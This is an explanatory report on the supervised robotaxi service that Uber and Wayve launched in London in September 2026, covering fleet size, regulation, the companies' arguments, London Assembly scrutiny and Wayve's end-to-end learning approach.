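# Uber and Wayve's supervised robotaxi service in London, launched September 2026

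## What Uber and Wayve began in London on 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026 Uber, the American ride-hailing company, and Wayve, a London company that develops self-driving software, began offering the public rides in cars that the software drives. A licensed driver sits behind the wheel of each car, watches the road and can take over. Passengers book through the usual Uber app, at the usual price, and can decline a self-driving car. The opening fleet was about a dozen electric Fords in a city of more than nine million people. Both companies eventually want to remove the driver, but neither had set a date when the service opened, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*.

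### Robotaxis, with and without a driver

A robotaxi is a car for hire that is driven by software, with or without a person on board to supervise. Many people use "driverless taxi" to mean the same thing, which causes a good deal of confusion about the London service. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026), a report from the New York Times, uses "driverless" in its headline and mentions the safety driver in its third paragraph. The London Assembly's *The rise of Robotaxis in London* (2026), a primer from the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor, treats the two terms as synonyms.

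Uber and Wayve sell supervised rides, in which software drives while a safety operator behind the wheel watches and can take control. Each time the operator takes control is called an intervention. Supervised rides differ from driverless rides, in which nobody in the car is able or required to drive.

Engineers have a finer scale. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels of driving automation:

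| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches constantly, ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions | May stop watching, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives in set conditions and reaches a safe stop unaided if something fails | Nothing, within those conditions |
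| 5 | Drives wherever a competent human could | Nothing |

When Uber and Wayve announced their London plans in June 2025, the trade press described them as Level 4, as in TransportXtra's *Wayve and Uber to launch Level 4 autonomy trials in the UK*. SAE assigns a level by what the designers intend the finished system to do, so a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 with a test driver aboard. But the safety operator in the cars now in service has to watch all the time and step in without being asked, as the driver of a Level 2 system does. The "Level 4" label is therefore fair as a description of the intended system but misleading about the ride passengers get today.

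British officials no longer use the levels. A Greater London Authority background paper notes that the Department for Transport (DfT), the ministry responsible for roads, now works with the idea of a "user-in-charge", someone in the car who is in a position to take control but is not driving while the system is on. The Next Web's *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May* explains that the London safety operators have a heavier duty than a user-in-charge, because they stay legally responsible for the car throughout the journey, even while the software is driving.

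Wayve's cars on the Uber app must have a licensed driver in them because, like ordinary Ubers, they are private hire vehicles. Private hire vehicles, or minicabs, must be booked in advance, while black cabs may be hailed in the street. Transport for London (TfL), the Mayor's transport authority, licenses both trades. To run without a driver, Uber and Wayve would need TfL's consent and a separate permit from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), part of the Department for Transport (DfT).

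### One ride from request to drop-off

Passengers request an UberX (the standard service), an Uber Electric or an Uber Comfort in the app and may be matched with a robotaxi. They cannot specifically request one, according to GreenFleet's *Uber and Wayve launch autonomous taxis in London*. They can improve their odds of a match by opting in under "Ride Preferences" in the app's settings. More than 140,000 Londoners had done so by the launch, according to Uber (2026).

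If a Wayve car is available, the app offers it, and the passenger can accept it or switch to a car without the software at any point before it arrives. The app shows the fare in advance. Uber promises that a Wayve car will not cost extra, and the Irish Times puts the price at "about the same" as for an ordinary car.

The car is an electric Ford Mustang Mach-E with cameras and radar around its body. The passenger unlocks the doors by phone, then uses a touchscreen inside to start the trip and follow the path that the software plans to take. The touchscreen is available in 64 languages, according to Wayve's launch release (2026). Because a driver is already in the car, the phone unlocking is presumably meant for the driverless cars that the companies hope to send later.

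The software then drives, and the safety operator can grab the wheel or tap the brakes if something goes wrong. Reporters rode along on 1 September, two days before the public could. On the Irish Times' route past Westminster Abbey, the Houses of Parliament and Big Ben, the operator kept his hands in his lap through every turn, pedestrian crossing and construction zone. On a demonstration for AFP near Big Ben the same day, the operator briefly took control at an intersection, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Two press rides cannot establish how often operators step in, but they show that the software can drive long stretches of central London by itself and that operators sometimes take control.

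Passengers can go anywhere in London except to or from an airport. This exclusion matters for a minicab service because Heathrow and London City airports are both in Greater London. The service area is still larger than the companies first planned. On a page published before the launch, Uber promised destinations only "across select boroughs".

### Who supplies what

Uber provides the app, the customers and the operator's licence that covers the trips. Wayve provides the Wayve AI Driver, software that uses camera and radar data to steer, brake and accelerate. Ford builds the car. Uber also invested in Wayve when the two became partners in 2024, as Sandle (2026) reported for Reuters in *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis*.

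It is unclear who owns the cars. The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* says Uber both owns and operates them. A month earlier, Radio X's *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences* (2026) said Wayve had received the vehicle licences and Uber would only operate the cars. The trade journalist Anthony James also called them Wayve's vehicles in *Wayve and Uber receive private hire vehicle licences from Transport for London* (2026). Ownership may have changed between these reports, or one of them may be imprecise. All three agree that passengers book with Uber.

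### How many cars

Press reports of the launch gave three different fleet sizes. Andrew Kersley, a reporter for the Londoner, put the fleet at 12 cars in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (2026). The Irish Times reported 15, and Reuters reported "fewer than 20".

In August TfL approved "up to 15 vehicles on a trial basis for a year", according to Caroline Russell, chair of the London Assembly's Transport Committee, quoted in the Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Reuters' phrase is consistent with any number up to 15. The only real disagreement is between Kersley's 12 and the Irish Times' fifteen "available", probably because the Irish Times gave the number authorised. Twelve is therefore probably the better estimate for opening day.

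Kersley compares those 12 cars with the 45,000 other licensed drivers on Uber's London app, which works out to one Wayve car for every 3,750 drivers. With all 15 cars on the road, it would be one for every 3,000. The comparison is rough because many Uber drivers work only part of a day or week, whereas a Wayve car can change operators at the end of a shift and keep running. Even if each of the 12 cars did the work of ten drivers, the service would account for about a quarter of one per cent of Uber's London trips. The Irish Times puts London's whole taxi and private hire trade at more than 120,000 drivers.

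At this size, the service is a trial with paying customers. A Londoner who uses Uber every week but has not opted in could easily go all year without being offered a Wayve car.

### From the 2025 announcement to December 2026

Wayve has tested on London's roads since 2018, and in 2023 it tested self-driving grocery deliveries with the supermarket Asda in Park Royal, in west London. In June 2025, the DfT promised that companies could start running taxis and buses without a safety driver on a small scale in spring 2026, with a possible wider rollout in 2027, according to the terms of the London Assembly's own inquiry. Uber and Wayve announced their London passenger pilot at the same time. The government had previously indicated a 2027 start, and the new date prompted both companies to speed up, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxis coming to UK streets in 2026*.

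London still had no robotaxi service of any kind at the end of spring 2026. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL was to blame, but Kersley, who spent two weeks interviewing people inside TfL and the companies, found that the causes were more complicated.

In June 2026, during London Tech Week, Uber opened an interest list in its app for people who wanted to try the cars. City AM's *Uber and Wayve open waitlist for London robotaxis* reported that the companies were by then saying publicly that a safety operator would be behind the wheel at first. They expected to start within months if regulators agreed. News that TfL had licensed the cars for private hire came on 5 August. Uber planned to give some people on the list early rides later that summer in exchange for feedback. The full public launch came on 3 September.

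The DfT had promised services without a safety driver in spring 2026, but London's service started about a season late, in September, and with a safety driver.

Little about the service seems to have changed since. The Transport Committee published its findings on robotaxis on 12 October. A week later, in *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026), the transport writer Christian Wolmar described "a couple of dozen" such vehicles on test runs around the city, all with safety drivers. Other companies were also testing cars in London, so that number doesn't show that Uber's fleet had grown. On 1 November Uber's cars still had licensed drivers and the rollout was "still-limited", according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). By early December neither company appears to have announced a larger fleet, a different operating area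 or a count of completed rides. If the trial year runs from TfL's approval, it will end around August 2027.

### What the service was first at

In its launch release, Wayve calls this the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service, which is accurate if "autonomous" includes supervised cars. Wayve also says that autonomous trips had never before been available in the United Kingdom, which is too broad. From May 2023 until early 2025, the bus company Stagecoach carried the public on self-driving buses between Fife and Edinburgh, also with a driver at the wheel. The London service was new because it let members of the public summon a software-driven car through an app and choose their destination.

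The launch was also Wayve's first public service anywhere, and it put the company ahead of two much larger rivals in its home city. Waymo, the robotaxi business of Google's parent Alphabet, was still testing in London without passengers. The Chinese company Baidu was at a similar stage with Freenow, a ride-hailing firm owned by Uber's competitor Lyft.

Robotaxis were already operating outside Britain. Uber offered them in Zagreb, Waymo was running cars with nobody at the wheel in more than a dozen American cities, and driverless cars had become a common sight in Beijing and Abu Dhabi. London's service was not driverless, and both announcements call the rides "supervised autonomous". Russell said in August that Uber and Wayve would begin "without actually operating in fully autonomous mode". When the service started taking bookings, no company had completed even the first stage of the permit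 process for driverless rides in London.

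## The case for the service made by the companies and ministers

Uber and Wayve defend their dozen supervised cars mainly by what they expect to follow. They argue that software that learns to drive from experience can drive in any city, and that if it copes in London, one of the hardest cities to drive in, it should cope elsewhere. They present putting a safety operator in every car as the responsible way to begin. Once the operators leave, they say, the cars will be safer than human drivers and easier to get hold of, and a British company will have a large part of a new industry.

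Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, mostly makes the technical case for the service, while Uber's managers talk about passengers and trust, and ministers talk about British industry. The trade body for British technology companies, techUK, has made the safety case. Some of the case rests on existing evidence, but the benefits to Londoners are nearly all forecasts.

### Software for any city, tried in a hard one

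Kendall co-founded Wayve in 2017 while studying for a PhD at Cambridge, according to the University of Cambridge's *Wayve*. Wayve and Uber claimed at the launch that Wayve's software "learns from experience, much like a human". It therefore needs no hand-written driving rules and no HD maps, the centimetre-scale maps of lanes, kerbs and signals that some self-driving companies prepare before they enter a city. Software that copes with unfamiliar streets makes expansion much cheaper, because the company doesn't have to pay for mapping and engineering in each new city. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, said Wayve's "globally scalable" approach made it an "ideal partner", RTTNews reported in June 2025.

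Wayve has some evidence that its software can drive in any city. During 2025 it drove one version of the software in more than 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan without retraining it for any of them. It had no earlier driving data from 219 of those cities, less than 10 kilometres' worth from another 260, and less than 100 kilometres' worth from 81 more (Wayve, 2026). But Wayve published no count of interventions with these figures, and a car can cross an unfamiliar city even if its supervisor has to take over every few miles. The drives are evidence that the software can work in new places, but they provide little evidence of how well it works there.

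The companies also use figures to argue that London is a hard place to drive. City AM reported that Kaity Fischer, a Wayve vice president, called the city an "incredible proving ground" with 20 times as much construction as San Francisco. In CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026), Kendall said London had more than ten times San Francisco's roadworks and more than ten times its cyclists and pedestrians. It isn't clear what either of them was counting. London has about eleven times San Francisco's population, so if these are citywide totals, ten times as many pedestrians is about what one would expect, and the streets need not be any busier. If the figures are per mile of road, London is a far harder place to drive.

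Even if London is harder to drive in than other cities, success there may not carry over to them. Wayve has trained its software on London's roads since 2018, so the software is probably best prepared for London. A good record there would be strong evidence that the software can manage old, crowded streets, but weaker evidence that it can manage a city Wayve has just entered. The 500-city tour is a more relevant test of that, even though its intervention counts are missing.

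### Starting with a driver in the car

Sarfraz Maredia, who runs Uber's self-driving business, said the launch would "build credibility with consumers as well as with the government", Sandle reported. The reasoning is that the safety operator can catch the software's mistakes while the companies gain experience of ordinary trips, passengers get used to the cars, and officials can see how the cars behave before deciding whether to let them run without an operator. Annie Duvnjak, another Uber manager, told City AM that new passengers start by watching the steering wheel and soon find the ride "magically boring".

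Both companies also promise to grow slowly. According to Wright's *How will ‘robotaxis’ work in London?*, Wayve told the London Assembly that the pilot phase would involve "dozens, not hundreds" of cars. At the launch, Uber said any growth would depend on demand, readiness and regulation.

This part of the case has support from outside the companies. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe autonomy research at Warwick Manufacturing Group, welcomed the launch and said the introduction of such systems must be "a gradual, carefully managed process" (University of Warwick, *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides*, 2026).

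Companies have tested self-driving cars in London under a government code of practice since 2017 "without serious incident", according to techUK (2026). Under that code and existing law, every test car needs a competent, licensed person ready to take control, as Connick (2026) explained to the Assembly on behalf of the DfT in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*. The record therefore reflects software and people working together, and supports the claim that supervised cars, like those in the present service, can be safe in London.

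A supervised start may well have been the responsible one, but it was not entirely the companies' choice. The trials that Wayve and Uber announced in June 2025 were to use "fully autonomous vehicles", and without a permit for driverless rides, they could legally start only with supervised ones.

### The promised benefits: safety, availability and British industry

techUK bases its safety argument on two figures: human error plays a part in 88% of collisions in Great Britain, and self-driving cars in other countries have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than the average human driver. The safety benefit these figures imply for London is a forecast. The 88% includes crashes that also had other causes, and software that avoids human mistakes can make different ones. The 82% cannot describe Wayve's cars in public service, because techUK published it in July and Wayve carried its first paying passengers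 in September.

In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee noted that the operators' safety claims come from studies of American cities, and it was not convinced that the results would hold on London's more complex roads.

The promised gains in availability also lie in the future. techUK expects driverless cars to give reliable door-to-door travel to older and disabled Londoners who cannot drive, and so improve their access to work and healthcare. Wright reported that Sarah Gates of Wayve told the Assembly the cars could meet "unmet need" in outer London and perhaps replace car club vehicles. The supervised service can do little to support these claims, because each Wayve car needs a licensed driver for every hour it works, as an ordinary minicab does, and so makes rides no easier to supply. Any large gain in availability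 depends on removing that driver.

Ministers talk most about industry. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, said that Wayve's "homegrown, British AI" showed that the country could be a "genuine world leader" (Leggett, 2026, *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London*). Heidi Alexander, the Transport Secretary, cited investment, skills and "more choice" for passengers. Business groups make a similar case: techUK forecasts new jobs in manufacturing, fleet maintenance and AI development, and BusinessLDN (2026), which represents London employers, wants the city to become a global leader in "responsible deployment".

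Wayve's fundraising shows that the investment is real, but the jobs are a forecast, as is the idea that Britain will keep most of the gains. Uber is American, the cars are Fords, and many of Wayve's largest backers are foreign. The government also has a financial interest in the outcome, because the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Wayve in February 2026.

techUK, which supports the service, has asked TfL and the Mayor to tell operators as early as possible what they will expect of them, and to keep local conditions in line with national guidance so that its members do not face different rules in each city. Connick wrote that the DfT expects London to play "a leading role in early deployments". The department missed its spring 2026 date for driverless services, and in June the government was aiming for fully driverless operations by 2027, according to Curry (2026), in *Uber’s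 London Robotaxi Waitlist Signals a Bigger Autonomous Ride-Hailing Push*.

### What Uber needs from London

Uber tried to build its own self-driving cars but sold that business in 2020 after costs rose sharply. It returned to the field from 2022 through partnerships, Curry writes. Other companies now supply the driving software, while Uber finds the passengers. Its app has offered, or is due to offer, rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, Motional's in Las Vegas, Avride's in Dallas and WeRide's in Dubai. Uber had 20 such partners around the world by the summer of 2025, according to its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in the company's quarterly results (Uber, 2025).

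Managers at Uber (2025) described the plan to investors later that year as a "hybrid future", with human drivers and self-driving cars in a single marketplace. Mixing them is practical because a robotaxi fleet large enough for a wet Friday night would mostly stand idle on a Tuesday morning, whereas human drivers can start and stop work as demand changes.

Uber benefits most when several robotaxi companies compete to supply its platform. If only one company had robotaxis that worked, it could dictate terms to Uber or sell rides directly to the public. Waymo, which supplies Uber in two American cities, is preparing to compete with Uber in London. Uber therefore has good reason, apart from the fares, to want Wayve to succeed there.

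London also matters to Uber for its size. When Wayve and Uber announced their plans in 2025, they described Britain as the largest market in which Uber had said it would try self-driving cars. In November of that year, Macdonald said in an Uber release for the Web Summit technology conference that "Europe is catching up fast", and credited Britain and Germany with the leading legal frameworks (Uber, 2025). Uber told investors the same month that it expected to have self-driving cars on its app in at least 10 cities by the end of 2026, and it named London among the places to come in 2026 and 2027, TheFly reported. The target counts cities, so a London service with 12 cars helps Uber meet it as much as one with 1,200 would.

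It is hard to see how the supervised service could make money, because passengers pay the usual price and there is still a driver to pay, on top of the software and the sensors. According to Curry, Uber keeps about 25% of a typical fare, and the companies have not disclosed how they share the money from a Wayve ride. Curry suggests that Uber could seek a much larger cut once there is no driver to pay. In the meantime, Uber can gain experience, goodwill and a better chance of permission to run without operators.

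### What Wayve needs from London

Wayve depends on investors. It raised $1.05 billion in 2024, according to The Robot Report, and another $1.2 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $8.6 billion. The American firm Eclipse, London's Balderton and a fund run by Japan's SoftBank led the second round. Microsoft, Nvidia, Uber and the carmakers Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis also invested.

Uber also promised Wayve more money as robotaxi deployments reach agreed milestones. In *Nvidia, Microsoft and SoftBank back self-driving startup Wayve in $1.5bn round*, Coulter (2026) puts the sum at $300 million and treats it as separate from a $1.5 billion round. Wayve's own figures suggest that the $1.5 billion includes it, with $1.2 billion raised in the round and $300 million to come from Uber. Uber's lawyers, Cooley (2026), confirm that the money is for deployments over several years in more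 than 10 markets. The payments give Wayve a financial reason to expand, alongside its promise to grow carefully. The companies did not list the milestones when they announced the deal, so it is unclear whether opening in London released any of the money.

Uber has made at least one other deal of this kind. In January 2026 it promised the Canadian company Waabi $250 million, tied to a plan to put at least 25,000 robotaxis on the Uber app, as Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune.

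Robotaxis are only part of Wayve's business. "Autonomy will not scale through city-by-city robotaxi deployments alone," Kendall said when Wayve announced the February funding. The company licenses its software to carmakers, who can adapt it to their own vehicles, and it uses the same underlying AI model for driver assistance and robotaxis. Nissan plans to build the software into its ProPILOT assistance system, with the first mass-produced cars due in the 2027 financial year. Those cars will steer and navigate by themselves while a person supervises, much as in the London taxis, but the supervisor will be an ordinary motorist rather than a trained operator.

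Given this plan, a small taxi service in Wayve's home city is partly a demonstration for carmakers. They can watch the software carry members of the public through difficult streets, without Wayve having to buy a large fleet. Under the February agreement, carmakers are to build the vehicles and Uber is to own and operate them. If those terms already apply in London, Uber owns the cars there.

In February the two companies planned to work together in more than 10 markets. By September the number was 12, with London the first and Tokyo due to follow before the end of 2026. The Tokyo service is to use a Nissan Leaf running Wayve's software on Drive Hyperion, Nvidia's computing and sensor system for self-driving vehicles, and the companies intend to bring the Leaf to London later, Leggett reported. Wayve is also working with Stellantis on a driverless taxi. *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London’s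 Roads*, an assessment by the analyst firm Futurum, lists that project and whether Tokyo opens on time among the things to watch into 2027.

Tokyo would be a more direct test than London of the claim that Wayve's software can drive in any city. The software would have to work in a different car, and Wayve has not spent eight years training it there.

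## The case for limits made by London's elected scrutineers and sceptics

Most objections to London's robotaxis concern the driverless fleets the companies hope to run later, rather than the dozen supervised cars on the Uber app today. The most thorough objections came from the London Assembly's Transport Committee, which took evidence through the summer of 2026 and decided that the companies had not yet made their case. Thomas Ableman, a former director of strategy and innovation at TfL, told the committee that the debate was starting from the wrong question. The transport writer Christian Wolmar welcomed the committee's report but goes further and expects the cars to prove unworkable in London.

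### Four months of evidence

Open Council Network's *Transport Committee* (2026), an automated summary of the first hearing, lists the committee's members as four Labour members, two Conservatives, one Liberal Democrat, one Reform UK member and the chair, Caroline Russell, a Green. The committee can question officials and publish recommendations, but it cannot grant or refuse permission for a service.

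On 9 June it questioned four outside experts: Ableman; Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London; Glenn Lyons, professor of future mobility at UWE Bristol; and Nick Reed, a consultant who sits on the DfT's science advisory council. Much of what they said was about control and information. In *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse*, Visavadia (2026) reported that Lyons thought London had "a gun to its head" because the DfT would make the licensing decisions. Reed described a "massive asymmetry" between what the companies know about their technology and what regulators know. Stilgoe wanted the law to make companies share data on near misses as well as crashes.

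The second hearing, announced in the London Assembly's *How safe are robocabs* (2026), was held on 24 June and covered safety. A July hearing dealt with TfL, which the London Assembly's *Robocabs in London* (2026) describes as a "consenting authority" for driverless services. By August the committee had also heard from the operators, the taxi and private hire trades, the DfT, and experts from San Francisco and Oslo. It commissioned a YouGov survey, in which more Londoners opposed the services than supported them.

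The committee published its report on 12 October. Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, quotes the report's key conclusion that the committee had not "currently" heard "sufficient evidence to persuade it that London should welcome autonomous passenger services". The word "currently" leaves room for the committee to change its mind, and most of its recommendations concern how TfL and the government should regulate the cars, which suggests it does not want to keep them out permanently.

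### What the streets are for

The committee's reasoning starts with what streets are for. In her foreword to the report, Russell describes London's streets as places where people "work, live and relax", and asks TfL to keep their "public purpose" in view. Road space in London is scarce and shared, so a company that wants to put a new kind of vehicle there should be able to say what Londoners will get in return. A passenger's convenience is not enough, because the car may also delay a bus or block a junction. Russell also raises pollution outside schools. This is a weaker point against an electric Ford, though its tyres and brakes still shed particles and it can hold up diesel vans when it stops.

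The committee turned this principle into a test by using the Mayor's Transport Strategy, the plan that guides TfL's decisions. The government lets a local transport authority consider its own policies when it decides whether to consent to a driverless service. The strategy aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries on the transport network (Vision Zero), cut traffic by 10 to 15 per cent, and have people make 80 per cent of trips on foot, by bicycle or by public transport. A robotaxi ride is a car trip, so it helps meet the 80 per cent target only if it takes someone to a station or bus stop for the rest of a longer journey.

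The London Assembly Transport Committee found "considerable uncertainty" about whether the promised benefits would serve these aims. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the operators' safety claims. The committee also heard of cars that hesitated or moved unexpectedly. It was dissatisfied with the plans for disabled passengers and for passengers in danger. Private hire drivers told the committee they were desperately worried about their livelihoods.

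The committee has a good reason to demand this evidence in advance. Under the present rules, TfL can give or withhold consent only once, before the government issues a permit, and has no formal role after that. Because it cannot correct a mistake later, it should require more proof at the start. The committee would prefer to change the rules so that TfL can issue and withdraw permits, and set limits on fleets, once the full regulations under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 take effect in 2027. The Department for Transport (2026) told the inquiry that national permits keep safety standards the same across Great Britain. If TfL could withdraw permits, the argument for demanding so much proof beforehand would weaken, because TfL could admit a few cars and remove them if they caused trouble.

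Applied strictly, the committee's standard could never be met, because the committee doubts that American results will carry over to London, and nobody can produce results from driverless rides in London until TfL consents to some. One solution would be a small driverless trial with a fixed number of cars in an agreed area. Wright suggests that TfL may negotiate terms of this kind, though it is unclear how TfL would enforce them. London also doesn't ask an ordinary minicab firm to show that its next hundred cars will advance the Mayor's strategy. The committee could fairly reply that the need to recruit drivers already limits how fast a minicab firm can grow.

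Russell's more basic objection, in *Consultation response on automated passenger services permitting scheme*, is that supporting self-driving vehicles "bakes in priority for motor vehicles" and leaves people who walk or cycle with scraps of space. Better software would not answer that objection and might strengthen it, since a car that works well attracts more passengers. The committee's report does not go that far. It asks TfL to begin research on how the technology could benefit the city, which was also Ableman's main theme.

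### Ableman's question: what would the cars be useful for?

Ableman told the committee that the first question about the cars is always "are these safe?", so people move away from asking "whether they are useful". Even a perfectly safe car can be a poor use of a road. If London asks only about safety, a company that passes that test in effect gets permission to decide where its cars go and what they are for.

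Ableman expects the companies to make choices that are bad for the city, for ordinary commercial reasons. *Norway offers lessons for London on self driving taxis* (Jaffer, 2026) describes the best outcome he expects from the commercial model as "another private hire fleet on the road, like Uber", whose size would not be limited by a shortage of drivers. Operators would send the cars to the busiest places, which have the most passengers but also the worst congestion. The cars would slow the buses, some bus passengers would switch to driving, and the extra traffic would slow the buses further. London has been trying to reduce the number of cars carrying only one person, and Ableman doubts that adding empty cars would help.

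Ableman proposed instead that TfL work out where driverless vehicles would improve transport and then hire operators to run them there. His example was Oslo, where trials began in 2019. The vehicles there carry the livery of Ruter, the city's public transport body, and take people in areas with poor public transport to rail and bus hubs. He thought a similar model could be "transformative for outer London". Keith Prince, the Reform UK member for Havering and Redbridge, suggested trials in those two boroughs, where people often struggle to get from one suburb to another.

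Ableman also mentioned that Oslo had met the Vision Zero goal in some years. That reflects Oslo's streets in general. A small trial of shuttle vehicles can hardly have caused it, so it shouldn't count in favour of the model. TfL would probably also have to pay the operators, at least at first, because fares in suburbs with few buses usually don't cover the cost of running the buses, and a driverless car would have to be very cheap to change that.

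More than 140,000 Londoners had opted in to the cars by the launch, and Uber and Wayve could argue that passengers are the best judges of what is useful. The opt-ins show interest but don't answer Ableman's point, because a ride can be useful to the person who books it and still be a nuisance to the 60 people on the bus behind. Wayve has told the Assembly that its cars could meet "unmet need" in outer London, so it agrees with Ableman about where they might do most good, but not about whether a company will send them there without a contract that requires it.

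Little of this applies to the present service, because every Wayve car has an operator on board. The cars are therefore never "zero occupancy" vehicles, and the fleet cannot outgrow the supply of operators. Ableman told the committee that London has "more time than we think" because the technology is still expensive and companies can deploy only limited numbers of vehicles. He thinks both the opportunity and the threat will arrive when the cost falls sharply, and that TfL should have its rules ready before then. It is hard to say how long that leaves, but Uber's agreement with Waabi, which includes a plan for at least 25,000 robotaxis, suggests that some in the industry expect costs to fall considerably.

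### Wolmar's doubts: crowds, caution and the meaning of "safe"

Wolmar has been sceptical about driverless cars for years and wrote a book against them, *Driverless Cars: On a Road to Nowhere*. In his post of 19 October 2026, he returned to what he calls the Holborn problem. Hundreds of people cross the road outside Holborn Underground station, in central London, all day. He argues that a cautiously driven car "will simply never get through the crowds".

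Wolmar makes this point briefly and leaves most of the reasoning unstated. A human driver gets through a crowd by creeping forward, and pedestrians give way partly because they can't be sure the driver will stop. If they learn that a certain kind of car always stops, they have no reason to wait for it. The developer could make the car drive more assertively, but it would then lose some of the caution that makes it safe. Better cameras would not remove this trade-off, because the car in Holborn already detects the pedestrians.

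He also describes overtaking, while cycling, a self-driving test car that had stopped in the middle of a one-way, single-lane street, apparently because it could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way. A London driver named Farrelly told The Irish Times of a similar case near Tower Bridge in August, in which two self-driving cars met face to face on a one-lane road and were stuck until their safety drivers took over. Several companies were testing in London by then, so the cars may not have been Wayve's. Two anecdotes can't show how often this happens, but a company that counted only collisions would not record either incident.

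Wolmar's "never" looks too strong, since the operator on one press ride kept his hands off the wheel all the way through Westminster, where there are plenty of pedestrians. A more defensible version of his claim is that the cars will get through, but slowly enough and with enough stops to annoy everyone behind them. He expects Londoners to make matters worse with pranks, such as putting traffic cones on the roof sensors or standing in front of the cars. A safety operator can get out and remove a cone, but a car with nobody in it has to wait for help.

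Wolmar's second argument is that the safety claims of Waymo and others are "flimsy in the extreme" because they define safety as avoiding collisions. Someone who gives up the Tube for a robotaxi may be in more danger than before, even if the robotaxi is safer than a car with a human driver. Suppose, for illustration, that a bus passenger runs a tenth of the risk per mile of someone in an ordinary car. A robotaxi with 82% fewer injury crashes, the figure that techUK cites from abroad, would then be nearly twice as dangerous per mile as the bus. People who would otherwise have driven or taken a minicab would be safer in such a robotaxi. Whether robotaxis make London safer therefore depends partly on which journeys they replace, which a comparison with human drivers leaves out.

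The two arguments partly conflict, because few people will leave the Tube for cars that can't get through central London. But the safety argument doesn't depend on the Holborn argument, and it matters more if the cars do work.

### Who could be persuaded, and by what

Wolmar and Farrelly, who expects the cars to be a "novelty" in London, doubt that the technology suits the city at all. Supervised rides can test that doubt fairly well. If operators hardly ever had to take over to get a car out of a crowd or a narrow street during a year of service, that would be strong evidence against Wolmar's prediction.

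The same record would not change Ableman's position, because he already accepts that the cars may work. He would want TfL to decide which journeys they serve. The committee's position is somewhere in between, since good results from London would address part of its concern about safety but little of its concern about traffic or jobs.

Several supporters of the cars hold views close to the committee's. BusinessLDN (2026) wants the cars in London, but in its evidence to the inquiry it asked TfL for a framework under which they would support Vision Zero, use road space efficiently, meet verifiable accessibility standards and supply data on congestion and safety. Siddartha Khastgir warned the committee in June against assuming that technology tested elsewhere was ready for London. He has since welcomed the supervised service and sees the immediate value of this stage in "the safety evidence it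 can generate", according to the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*.

In *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, issued on 3 December 2026, the London Assembly called on the Mayor and TfL to research a public transport-led model for autonomous vehicles.

### The questions in dispute

- Can software that learns from experience cope with London's streets, and with cities it has not seen before?
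- How safe should the cars be, compared with what, and who should check?
- What can rides with a safety operator prove about rides without one?
- Should the government or TfL decide when the operators may leave and how many cars may run?
- Can disabled passengers, or passengers in danger, rely on a car with no driver?
- Will the cars replace other car journeys, or add traffic and take people off buses and trains?
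- What will happen to the people who now drive for a living, and will rides get any cheaper?
- How much should it count that more Londoners oppose the cars than support them?
- Would success in London be a good reason for other European cities to admit them?

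## How Wayve's system learns to drive, and the dispute over that method

Wayve trains one large neural network, largely on recordings of people driving, to turn sensor data into a path for the car. Engineers call this end-to-end learning. Older self-driving systems divide the job among separately designed parts and rely on a high-definition map. Waymo now uses large networks too, but it keeps the map and adds an independent safety check, arguing that a learned driving system isn't safe enough without them. Wayve thinks such additions would limit its software.

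### From sensor data to a planned path

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that are set during training. When Uber and Wayve say the software "learns from experience", they mean that the cars log data, engineers use the data to train a new version of the network, and the cars then run that version. A car doesn't improve as it drives around London. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall said that Wayve updates its large models month by month.

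While the car is moving, the software repeats the same steps many times:

1. The cameras and radar record the surroundings.
2. The first layers of the network, called encoders, compress the images into a much shorter list of numbers. No engineer decides what each number stands for. The network keeps whatever helped it drive well in training.
3. The network combines these numbers with a goal, such as turning left at the next junction.
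4. It produces a path for the car to follow.
5. Control software turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration.

Wayve's researchers described an early form of this design in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (2019), in which a network given camera images and a route command drove a real car through city traffic. Their *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021) described the network's job as estimating the motion the car should make, and cautioned that connecting a network directly to the controls would not solve driving. In a car with seven or eight cameras, radar and lidar, the network has to process tens of millions of numbers ten times a second, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*.

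Passengers can see the result of step 4 on the touchscreen. It may show that the car plans to pull out around a van, but it won't show what in the images led to that plan.

A modular system does the same job with parts that engineers can examine separately. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van. The perception part identifies her as a cyclist 12 metres ahead and estimates her speed. The prediction part calculates that she will probably swing out around the van, and the planning part applies its rules and keeps the car behind her. All three parts use an HD map of the lanes and kerbs. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis that favours Wayve's approach, points out that engineers must design much of this by hand, including the features that perception passes on and the rules that produce the plan.

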